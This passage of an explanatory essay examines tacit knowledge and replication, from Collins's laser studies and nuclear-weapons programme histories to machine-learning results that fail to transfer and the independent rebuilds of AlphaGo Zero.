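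A failed replication cannot settle such a dispute, because the original author can always reply that the other team did the experiment badly. Collins argues that scientists get out of the circle by other means, including arguments from theory and judgements about who is competent. In Weber's case, critics had to persuade their colleagues that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling.

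The sapphire measurement falls in between. A high $Q$ can't be seen directly, as a smoking wall can. But a crystal can lose energy in many ways and gain it accidentally in very few, so a clumsy experimenter will nearly always measure too low a value. A high reading was therefore good evidence of a high $Q$, while a low one could result from either a poor crystal or poor technique. When the Glasgow group was getting only low readings, it trusted the Russian result because it had met the Russian researchers.

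### Can knowledge of how to build a bomb be lost?

If skill exists only in people who practise it, it should disappear when they stop. An article by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), applies this idea to nuclear weapons. They argue that if the laboratories closed and their staff died without training successors, a country that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it, even if it had kept the documents. They are disputing the common claim that the bomb cannot be "uninvented".

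They first describe how badly the inventors of the atomic bomb underestimated the work. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The nuclear physics was fairly well understood from the start, and most of the extra labour went into engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

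Their interviews with American designers in later decades gave a similar picture. The designers had large computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured result, and they relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. They thought a newcomer with a background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found he couldn't.

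The third kind of evidence is how long later programmes took. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each programme, and the dates for the first five countries are the best documented.

| Programme | Start to first test | What the team could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | No earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Detailed documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos |
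| Britain | 1947–1952 | Several people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No experienced designers |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some Soviet help, but no experienced designers |

All the later programmes took longer than the original, including the Soviet and British ones, which set out to copy the American design. This fits the idea that documents are not enough. But the Soviet team, which had only documents, took a year less than the British team, which had personal contact, and that fits less well with the idea that contact between people makes the difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Britain spent less on the effort and that other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. They also note that every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, so nobody can say how much of the time went on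 learning to design a weapon.

One American case avoids that problem. The United States opened another weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything written at Los Alamos and use the national stock of nuclear material. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly. However, Livermore had chosen to try something different from Los Alamos, so its failures are better evidence that new designs are difficult than that old ones are difficult to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if the skill is purely local, and that some of the testimony about judgement came from people who were arguing against a ban on testing and had a reason to say that written knowledge was not enough.

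They conclude that the need for tacit knowledge would act like friction, slowing reinvention but not preventing it, partly because everybody would still know that a bomb is possible. Dennis reaches much the same view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, which argues that a programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. More recently, Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make it hard for a state to rearm.

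### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 American officials wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets, and the laboratory at Livermore gave the job to three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the three began in a university library and used only unclassified sources. They handed in a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

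The Nth Country Experiment took its name from the question of which country would be the last, or *n*th, to get the bomb. Its result is hard to reconcile with the view that a designer needs years of apprenticeship. MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose interviewees worked on sophisticated weapons, accept that simpler ones may require less judgement. The three physicists' work suggests that this qualification is necessary.

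But the three physicists had help that a small country would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary took the description to experienced bomb designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the answer. The physicists never met the designers, so they could not learn by watching them. Still, they learned some of what Livermore knew from each answer, and they did not have to make the tests work themselves. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which one of them later called their big advantage over the scientists of the 1940s.

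*Nautilus* concludes that the obstacle for a would-be nuclear power is nuclear material rather than know-how, but the experiment tested only the know-how of design, because nobody built the bomb. A paper design can show that public knowledge is enough to produce a plan that experts expect to work, but not that its designers could make the parts or would notice what was wrong when one malfunctioned. Those tasks had increased the staff from 43 to thousands. The physicists who worked from the TEA laser's circuit diagram also had a sound design, and they found out about the lead only when they switched the laser on.

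### From laboratory benches to software

Generalising from this evidence to machine learning without some checks would be rash. The evidence covers seven laboratories working on one type of laser, one measurement on crystals, and a handful of secret weapons programmes. Collins warned in 1974 that his case probably illustrated his point unusually well. The field was new, so physicists had not picked up the skills as students, and the work was experimental, so the skills showed up in visible objects.

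A recent study, mostly of psychology, gives some idea of what carries over to other fields. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 projects that Dutch funders had paid to repeat well-known studies. They interviewed the project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and watched the work in six of the projects. Many of the researchers had expected to follow a recipe. One thought her project would be easy because the instructions and tasks were all in a computer program that she only had to move to a newer version. She ended up telling an assistant to practise with the eye tracker on a housemate until the assistant had a "feeling" for it. Another assistant copied her supervisor to learn to be "strict and cold" enough to put participants under stress.

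In the project most relevant to machine learning, much of the work was data analysis. The researcher, who was repeating an analysis of scanner data, thought the original paper was good and detailed, but said she could not have repeated the analysis at all without talking to the authors. What she needed from them was their choices about how to process the data, not a physical technique like greasing a thread, and they could have written down any of these choices had they thought of it. The choices affected the result, since one of the original hypotheses held up under the old method and failed under her more modern one.

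Brenninkmeijer and colleagues looked for the things Collins had described and did not count how many of the projects would have failed without the original authors, so their study is a weak test of how common the problem is. It does suggest that written methods still leave gaps after half a century, despite a reform movement devoted to closing them. Even protocols recently written for others to follow needed explaining over video calls.

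The circuit diagram is therefore the part of the laser story that should carry over to software. People who draw such diagrams leave out what they believe is irrelevant, and so do people who write machine-learning papers, which is a problem for anyone trying to write new code from a paper. The British group whose exact copy did not work is a poorer guide, because physicists can copy only what they notice, whereas copying a program also copies any knowledge in it that nobody has recognised. Once researchers release their code, the nearest equivalent of the laser's electrical lead is something outside the program, such as the data or the machines.

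The need for tacit skill can also fade with time. Dennis describes how the first laboratories to use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each depended on a technician with "golden hands", whereas laboratories now buy a machine. Laser builders could likewise buy a TEA laser within a few years of the announcement. If machine learning is similar, reading a paper will be least adequate for the newest techniques, which are the ones a leading company most wants to protect, and the advantage from each technique will fade as others turn it into standard tools.

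The experimenters' regress may carry over best of all. The Dutch funders' researchers tried to avoid it by agreeing beforehand what would count as success. In one project, where 98% of the original participants had behaved as predicted, the team argued over whether 50% or 75% would count as success. Another team's registered criteria implied that the effect had not appeared in every laboratory, and some members later thought the criteria were wrong. In machine learning, a model that writes working programs is like the laser, since anyone can run the programs to check. But suppose a paper reports that a new training method lowers a model's error by 1%, and another team tries the method and finds no gain. The team may have chosen a bad learning rate, or the method may never have produced a gain, and they have no test as clear as whether a laser makes a wall smoke.

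## Published improvements that vanish when others implement them

A team that tries a published training method and sees no gain may get every missing setting from the inventors and still fail to reproduce the improvement. In that case the team had enough information to follow the method, but the improvement came from something particular to the inventors' experiment, such as a poorly tuned rival method, a lucky run or an unmentioned feature of their code. The team may therefore have no missing skill to learn, unlike researchers who could learn one by visiting a laboratory with a working TEA laser.

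When a replication fails, it is hard to tell whether the paper or the method is at fault. Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 papers for *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. He succeeded with 85% of the 26 papers whose authors answered his questions, but with only one of the 24 whose authors never replied, though authors may be more willing to answer questions about methods that work. He rarely suspected that a result was false, and mostly blamed unclear notation, missing steps and "minor" settings that made a big difference. But he had not recorded his reasons at the time. He also faced the experimenters' regress, since his own program could have been to blame.

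Researchers can partly avoid this problem by implementing many published methods in one program and testing them side by side. If a few methods show a clear gain and the others don't, the program is probably not the reason the others failed to improve results.

### Changes to the Transformer

Nearly all language models use the Transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 variants of it. They started from a standard model with 223 million parameters, made one change at a time, and trained each version on about 34 billion tokens with almost the same hyperparameters. They then compared the versions' loss on unseen text, scores after further training on three language tasks, and quality of translation from English to German.

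Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes or ones that made the model bigger or slower. One of the small changes, SwiGLU, replaces a formula inside each layer and lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Several of the other successful modifications were developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. These methods may depend on features of the surrounding program that nobody has noticed, which would be unrecognised knowledge. The people involved may also matter, since Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, had worked on that codebase and co-authored the comparison.

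Narang and colleagues considered whether they had programmed the methods incorrectly. They asked the researchers who developed 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all said it was correct. They also tried to improve the Universal Transformer's results by testing 25 configurations. Only two did better than their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the unmodified model's 2.182 after the same amount of training.

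At Tencent, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications, most of them newer, and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's "random" choices. Its average score on 12 tests varied with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications beat the unmodified model by more than twice that. But someone who tests 19 useless modifications at the usual 5% level of significance has a good chance of finding at least one that seems to work:

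$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62.$$

After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two gains remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. Five modifications made the model clearly worse.

The title is a little harsher than the results justify. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven of the more promising versions at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They compared all seven with a single run of the unmodified model, so an unusually low score on that run could have made them all look better. But the noise would have to be much larger than at 1.2 billion parameters to explain gaps that large. A laboratory that rejected every method that failed the strict test would probably have missed some useful ones.

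### Trying harder with one method than the other

A researcher may spend months adjusting a new method and then compare it with an older one using settings from someone else's paper. Suppose that the two methods are equally good, and that the score from any one attempt varies around the same average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score from $n$ attempts is

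$$\mu + 0.4\,e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For five attempts $e_5 \approx 1.163$, and for 100 attempts $e_{100} \approx 2.508$. A researcher who tries the new method 100 times and the old one five times should therefore expect to report a gain of

$$0.4 \times (2.508 - 1.163) \approx 0.54 \text{ points}.$$

Each of the 105 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best one comes from the new method with probability 100/105, or about 95%.

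The result that someone replicating the work gets depends on why the scores varied. If the variation was pure luck, a single new run of the winning version will score about a point lower on average. If some settings are better than others, copying the winning settings will reproduce the published score, but the advantage over the old method will disappear once someone tries 100 settings for that method too.

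Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found noise of about this size. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better, on the Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection. Seeds and rounding errors together shifted perplexity by roughly 0.4. They then ran the same automatic hyperparameter search on the LSTM, an architecture from 1997, and on two newer architectures.

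| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automatic search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All the models in the table have between 24 and 28 million parameters. The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the Recurrent Highway Network gained less from the search because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They also retrained their best models with new random seeds, and the original scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. The best of four equally good runs would typically beat the average by that much through luck alone, so most of the improvement was real. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network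 scored about the same, so the LSTM had caught up with the newer designs but did not beat them everywhere.

Eight years later, the same thing was happening with optimisers, the rules that turn each gradient into a change in the parameters. Most language-model developers used one called AdamW, while a series of papers claimed that alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care on models of up to about half a billion parameters, changing one setting at a time until nothing helped. They defined the speed-up as

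$$\frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}},$$

where the two $D$s are the numbers of training tokens that AdamW and the new optimiser need to reach the same loss. No alternative exceeded about 1.4. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this one number made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which was as much as most of the papers had claimed for their new optimisers.

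Giving every method the same settings is also unfair. Lion, one of the alternatives, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. This is a reasonable objection to both Transformer comparisons, which mostly used the same settings for every version. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful improvement should not need special tuning, and Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the problem of unequal effort. Their results are a good guide for adding a method to an existing training recipe without retuning, but a company that can retune everything might still benefit from a method that failed their tests.

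### Lucky runs

Luck can affect results even when nobody has tuned anything. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so early accidents affect what it learns from later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same method ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the averages. Ten runs can be divided like this in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that such a difference can arise by chance, but not how often. Still, some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, and others reported only their best few.

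The problem persisted when researchers began applying reinforcement learning to language models that reason at length before answering. They often tested these models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine finished models 20 times each on small mathematics tests like this one. Each model's scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computer cluster could shift its AIME 2024 score by up to eight points. The paper also cites several earlier warnings about unreliable comparisons, including one by Musgrave and colleagues from 2020 about metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two things are.

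They then retested published improvements to a small DeepSeek model, averaging ten runs on the competition tests. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three Open-RS variants, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Another variant, DeepScaleR, however, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held up on other tests.

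Larger tests make luck and hardware less of a problem. Zhao and colleagues trained their unmodified model from scratch on two brands of chip and got average scores of 48.20% and 48.21% on their 12 tests. Scores on individual tests differed by up to about 2.5 points, but these differences nearly cancelled out.

### Gains that come from uncredited code

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a popular method of reinforcement learning. Its policy is the rule by which the program chooses actions, and changing that rule too much in one step can ruin what the program has learned. An earlier method, TRPO, limits the size of each step with an expensive calculation. PPO uses a cheaper device called clipping. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO tries to increase the average of

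$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

which removes the incentive to push $\rho$ beyond a narrow band around 1 in the direction that $A$ favours. PPO got higher scores than TRPO, and people generally credited the clipping.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO program that the original paper described only in passing or not at all. For example, the program rescaled the rewards, chose the network's starting values differently, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of these changes in all 16 combinations, with five seeds each and the best learning rate for each combination, and three of the four made a significant difference. They then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the extra changes, which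 affected the final score more than the choice between the two methods did. Clipping also failed to keep $\rho$ inside its band. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues also found that PPO did just as well with clipping turned off, and a later catalogue listed 37 details that a programmer needs to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

Someone who implemented PPO from the formula would therefore have included the clipping but missed most of the gain. Copying the program would have reproduced the gain, but the person copying it would probably have credited the clipping. That is enough for a team that only wants PPO's performance. If the team later moves the idea into a new system, though, the wrong explanation will lead it to leave out parts that seem unimportant but produced most of the gain.

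Hidden details also affect the older method in a comparison. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same settings on the simulated running task and got average scores of about 1,940, 830 and 200. A new method could beat TRPO easily or lose to it badly, depending on which implementation it was compared with.

Wen and colleagues found a subtler case in Sophia, an optimiser whose inventors claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW. The inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but the program they used did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW needs a much lower learning rate when shuffling is poor. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. Asking the inventors would probably not have uncovered this, since there is no sign they knew the shuffling mattered.

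### Contaminated and overused tests

A model can also score well because the test data influenced its training. Hicsonmez and colleagues list bad practices in published code, including training on the test data, checking test scores to decide when to stop training, and reporting the best of several attempts. They also say they have seen researchers leave difficult examples out of a test. They are speaking from experience and give no counts, so it is unclear how common these practices are.

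Researchers can check a published improvement by running the model on a newer edition of the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. One method, LIMR, raised a model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 questions, but on the 2025 questions the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. The harder 2025 questions can't fully explain this, because OpenThinker, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, improved from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 questions and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 questions.

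Hochlehnert and colleagues call the LIMR pattern overfitting, meaning that the method had adapted to a particular test. The same pattern could appear if test questions had leaked into the training data or if researchers had kept whichever version did best on the 2024 questions, and we can't tell which happened from the scores alone. In each case, a rival who copied the method exactly could replicate the published score on the old test without having a model that was better at mathematics, which would be a failure of emulation.

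### Gains that shrink as models grow

Some improvements are real on the models where researchers first measured them but shrink on larger ones. The best optimisers in the comparison by Wen and colleagues were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size they no longer improved scores on practical tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 66.98%. A 1.1-fold speed-up would still save about 9% of the training tokens, which would be useful on an expensive run if it held at larger sizes.

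It is uncertain whether Muon's advantage over AdamW lasts as models get larger. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they did not train a model of that size. They also note that the Chinese developer Moonshot used a variant of Muon for its much larger model Kimi K2. That doesn't prove that Muon was faster there, but it does show that Moonshot, which had a lot to lose, thought the method worth using.

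A modification can also become unstable in a larger model. HybridNorm, which changes where each layer rescales its signals, was one of the two modifications that passed Zhao and colleagues' strict test at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, training broke down with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A likely theoretical explanation is that HybridNorm lets signals grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Different settings might have prevented the breakdowns, but Zhao and colleagues did not retune any of the methods.

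Their evidence against another method, HyperConnections, is weaker. The method made the smaller model worse and broke down in the larger one, but the shared program allowed only a simplified version. The method's inventors had reported good results from a fuller version in a larger model, so this may be another failed reimplementation rather than a false claim.

### Learning what to ignore

A rival that works from papers therefore needs to know which published methods fail, as well as how to implement the ones that work. In the earlier of the two Transformer comparisons, about five of more than 40 modifications passed, by Zhao and colleagues' count. In the later one, two of 19 did. Each useless method a rival adopts takes engineers' time and may make training less stable. A leading company that has already tried and rejected these methods can spend that time on something else, and it has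 little reason to publish its failures.

On small models, though, a rival can gain much of this knowledge with little compute. Each of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 1.2 billion parameters took eight chips about 16 hours, so one run for each of the 19 modifications takes roughly 2,400 chip-hours, which is trivial for a company that trains on thousands of chips. Careful tuning takes more. Finding out which methods fail only at full size is expensive, and the leader's private record is probably most valuable there.

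Open comparisons also make a lot of negative knowledge public. A reader who trusted Narang and colleagues in 2021 would have chosen SwiGLU and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling signals, and skipped most of the rest. According to Zhao and colleagues, both are now part of the standard design that Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral share. Wen and colleagues released their code and the logs of their runs, including settings that did not work. The logs contain many entries of the kind missing from the public record in the invented recipe at the start, where a learning rate made the loss blow up. Followers can also learn from what other developers leave out. When Wen and colleagues wrote, developers of large models had mostly kept AdamW despite the claims for its rivals, so scepticism about those claims was hardly one laboratory's secret.

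Using this public knowledge still takes some judgement, because careful comparisons can disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, but Semenov and colleagues published a similar study at about the same time and found that Mars and another optimiser, AdEMAMix, both beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, which suit a few chips, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million, to keep 128 chips busy. A rival choosing between Muon and Mars would need to know that batch size matters and test both at the batch size it planned to use.

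## Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero from its paper

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Silver and Hassabis (2017), of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, announced it in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That result left little room to doubt that the improvement was real, as there may be when others cannot reproduce a published improvement. DeepMind published a detailed paper but neither the code nor the trained network. Several groups rebuilt the program from the paper, and some kept unusually frank records of what went wrong.

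### How the program learns

The paper is *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017). Their program has a single neural network. Given a position $s$, it returns

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $p$ contains a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points on the board, or passing) and $v$ is a forecast of the result, from −1 if the player to move will lose to 1 if that player will win.

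The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations 1,600 times. Each exploration starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N$ is how often the search has tried a move, $P$ is the network's probability for that move, and $Q$ is the average forecast from the positions the move led to. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. When an exploration reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

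The visit counts then become a set of move probabilities, $\pi$. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks a move at random in proportion to the counts, which gives variety. After that it plays the most-visited move. At the end of the game the rules decide the winner, so every position in the game gets a result $z$ of 1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to lower

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

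The first term of the loss function penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The search usually finds better moves than the network would, so the network improves by imitating it. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. A new network that was only equally strong would pass by luck about one time in 50. DeepMind's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. A 40-day run with a larger network took 29 million games.

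In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the 55% test and always used the latest network. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Most of the rebuilds ended up closer to this simpler version.

### What the paper specified and what it left open

Silver and colleagues' paper is more detailed than the invented recipe at the start. They described the network layer by layer and gave the batch size, the learning rate at each stage, the number of recent games to train on, the random noise that makes the search try unlikely moves, and the share of games to play to the end without resigning.

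The AlphaGo Zero paper gives no value for $c$, the constant that controls how much the search explores, although it mentions that the search settings were tuned automatically. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an account of Facebook's rebuild, lists two other omissions: the number of machines that played the training games, and the size of the "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that keeps parallel searches from all exploring the same line.

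Other gaps were harder to notice because the text looked complete. After move 30 the program plays the most-visited move, but Facebook's team and the developers of Minigo, another rebuild, both found the paper ambiguous about whether the network should learn to predict only that move or the whole spread of visits. A sentence about playing 25,000 games "in each iteration" also misled Minigo's developers. They planned for half that number per network, then noticed that 4.9 million games divided by 700 saved networks comes to only 7,000.

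The missing value of $c$ mattered less than one might expect. Tian and colleagues tried three values and found 1.5 clearly the best. Minigo's developers saw no real difference between 0.8 and 2.0, though they were changing other things at the time. KataGo, the most efficient of the rebuilds, uses 1.1. The virtual loss didn't need to be exact either. A setting of 0.5 won 49% of games against the obvious choice of 1, though 0.1 won only 22%. A competent team could find workable values for both with modest experiments.

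### Four rebuilds

| Program | Who built it and when | Compute | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers, from 2017 | Volunteers' own computers, over more than a year | Superhuman, and its later networks beat ELF OpenGo |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook, first version April 2018, paper 2019 | About 74 GPU-years | Beat four leading professionals 20–0 |
| Minigo | Go enthusiasts using Google's machines, from November 2017 | 800 of Google's TPU chips for ten days in one run | Even with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by 2019 |
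| KataGo | David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, 2019 | About 1.4 GPU-years | Won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo |

The GPUs in these cases were usually Nvidia V100s, graphics chips that data centres used for machine learning at the time. None of these programs could play against AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had not released it. Tian and colleagues therefore wrote only that their program was "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller network.

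Leela Zero mainly lacked compute. Pascutto had the program ready but not the trained parameters, and warned that recomputing them would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. In the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian estimated that the self-play for DeepMind's three-day run would take 15.5 years on one GPU. The two figures probably assume different chips, and perhaps different runs, but by either estimate a single home computer would be far too slow. Pascutto therefore had volunteers run the self-play games and upload the results, starting with small networks. The Leela Zero team also corrected a flaw in DeepMind's design that made the edge of the board easier to detect for black than for white.

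A lack of knowledge still delayed Leela Zero somewhat. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that bugs slowed learning in the first 10–15% of its run. The project later trained partly on games from Facebook's stronger networks, so its final strength did not come entirely from its own games.

Facebook had the compute, and it had a superhuman program about six months after DeepMind's paper. Much of the recorded effort went into making 2,000 GPUs do the work of Google's faster chips. The team ran 32 copies of the game-playing program on each GPU and switched from AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which machines abandon their games when a new network arrives, to AlphaZero's, in which they continue with it. That made self-play more than five times as fast. In a 12-hour test with small networks, the one trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the other 100–0.

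The first ELF network, which beat the professionals, was not reproducible because the team had changed the code during training, so Tian and colleagues had to train another for the paper. That run lasted 16 days and reached superhuman strength after nine.

### Bugs that did not stop the learning

Minigo best shows how a team worked from the published papers. Its developers, who were independent of DeepMind, tried to reproduce the papers as faithfully as they could. Their log, *Results*, covers about 15 attempts.

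In its first run, on a small board in November 2017, the team got batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, "entirely wrong". They think this slowed progress about tenfold. The program still learned to play reasonably, so they assumed the code would also work on the full board. After several weeks there, they discovered that the learning rate was falling on a schedule that was wrong by a factor of ten. They then rewrote the data handling in a way that left the network training on what was effectively noise. In a much later run, they forgot to turn on the rotation of training positions until around the 115th network.

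Few of these errors came from gaps in the paper. Silver and colleagues had given the learning-rate schedule, stated that they rotated the positions, and specified that 10% of games should run to the end without resignation. Minigo's developers used 5%, then 20%, and finally went back to 10% after realising that playing out too many decided games filled the training data with useless positions. The paper had given them the right number, but they didn't know that it mattered. Collins found the same kind of mismatched salience among laser builders.

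Batch normalisation also caused problems for Facebook, for a different reason. The usual software keeps running averages of the signals, and these lagged behind the network as it changed. Tian and colleagues replaced them with fresh averages every 1,000 steps, which made the program noticeably stronger. They also added an option for this to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, so later users could get the fix without having to discover the problem.

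A badly built Go program still learned, but more slowly, or it stopped improving too soon, unlike a badly built TEA laser, which did not work at all. Facebook's team once mistakenly gave the move probabilities only 1/362 of their proper weight in training, and the program still reached the level of a good amateur. This makes bugs hard to find, because the builders can't tell whether a weak program has an error or needs more games.

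### The value of a move nobody has tried

By September 2018, Minigo's developers had about 600 TPUs and could finish a full training run in two weeks. They had matched the published settings as closely as they could, and their program could beat professionals. But it still lost to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even after they added compute and took more care with the settings.

The trouble was in the search formula, which needs a $Q$ for moves that the search has not yet tried. Silver and colleagues wrote that it starts at 0. On a scale from −1 to 1, that means an even game. Suppose that the player to move is slightly behind, so that the search's favourite move has a $Q$ of −0.2 and a network probability of 0.5, and that all 100 explorations so far have gone through it. With $c = 1.5$, its score is

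$$-0.2 + 1.5\times 0.5\times\frac{\sqrt{100}}{101} \approx -0.13.$$

A hopeless move with a probability of 0.001 and no visits scores $0 + 1.5\times 0.001\times 10 = 0.015$. The search therefore tries it and every other untried move before returning to the sensible one. If untried moves start at the current position's average of −0.2, the search tries the hopeless move only after about 500 visits to the sensible one. If they start at −1, a certain loss, it does so only after about 285,000 visits, far more than the 1,600 explorations in a search.

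Starting untried moves at a value of 0 seemed so odd that the Minigo team had mostly used the position's average value instead. Go programmers had argued about the point on a mailing list soon after the paper came out, and one of its main authors replied, but they still disagreed about what the reply meant. In September 2018 the Minigo team tried 0 as written and stopped the run after three days because it was unstable. Three runs later, they learned from a forum for Leela Chess Zero, a chess project descended from Leela Zero, that AlphaGo Zero had started untried moves at the value of a loss.

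They made the switch partway through a run, and the program became much stronger. It beat the last network Leela Zero produced before that project began using Facebook's games. It could also read "ladders", long forced sequences of captures that human beginners learn early. Earlier Minigo networks had often misjudged them. The developers had considered this setting before but dismissed it because they thought following one line so deeply went against the spirit of the search.

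The misunderstanding may have come from the choice of scale. Silver and colleagues describe $v$ both as a number between −1 and 1 and as an estimate of the probability of winning. If the search used probabilities, 0 would mean a certain loss, and the paper would be correct as printed. In Collins's later terms, the missing detail is relational tacit knowledge, since a clear sentence could have conveyed it. The misunderstanding held Minigo back for about a year, although the team was fixing other problems for most of that time.

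KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo without using DeepMind's setting for untried moves. It initially values these moves slightly below the position's average, a rule that Wu took from Leela Zero. A team needed a sensible rule for untried moves to emulate AlphaGo Zero, but it needed DeepMind's specific rule only if it wanted to replicate the system.

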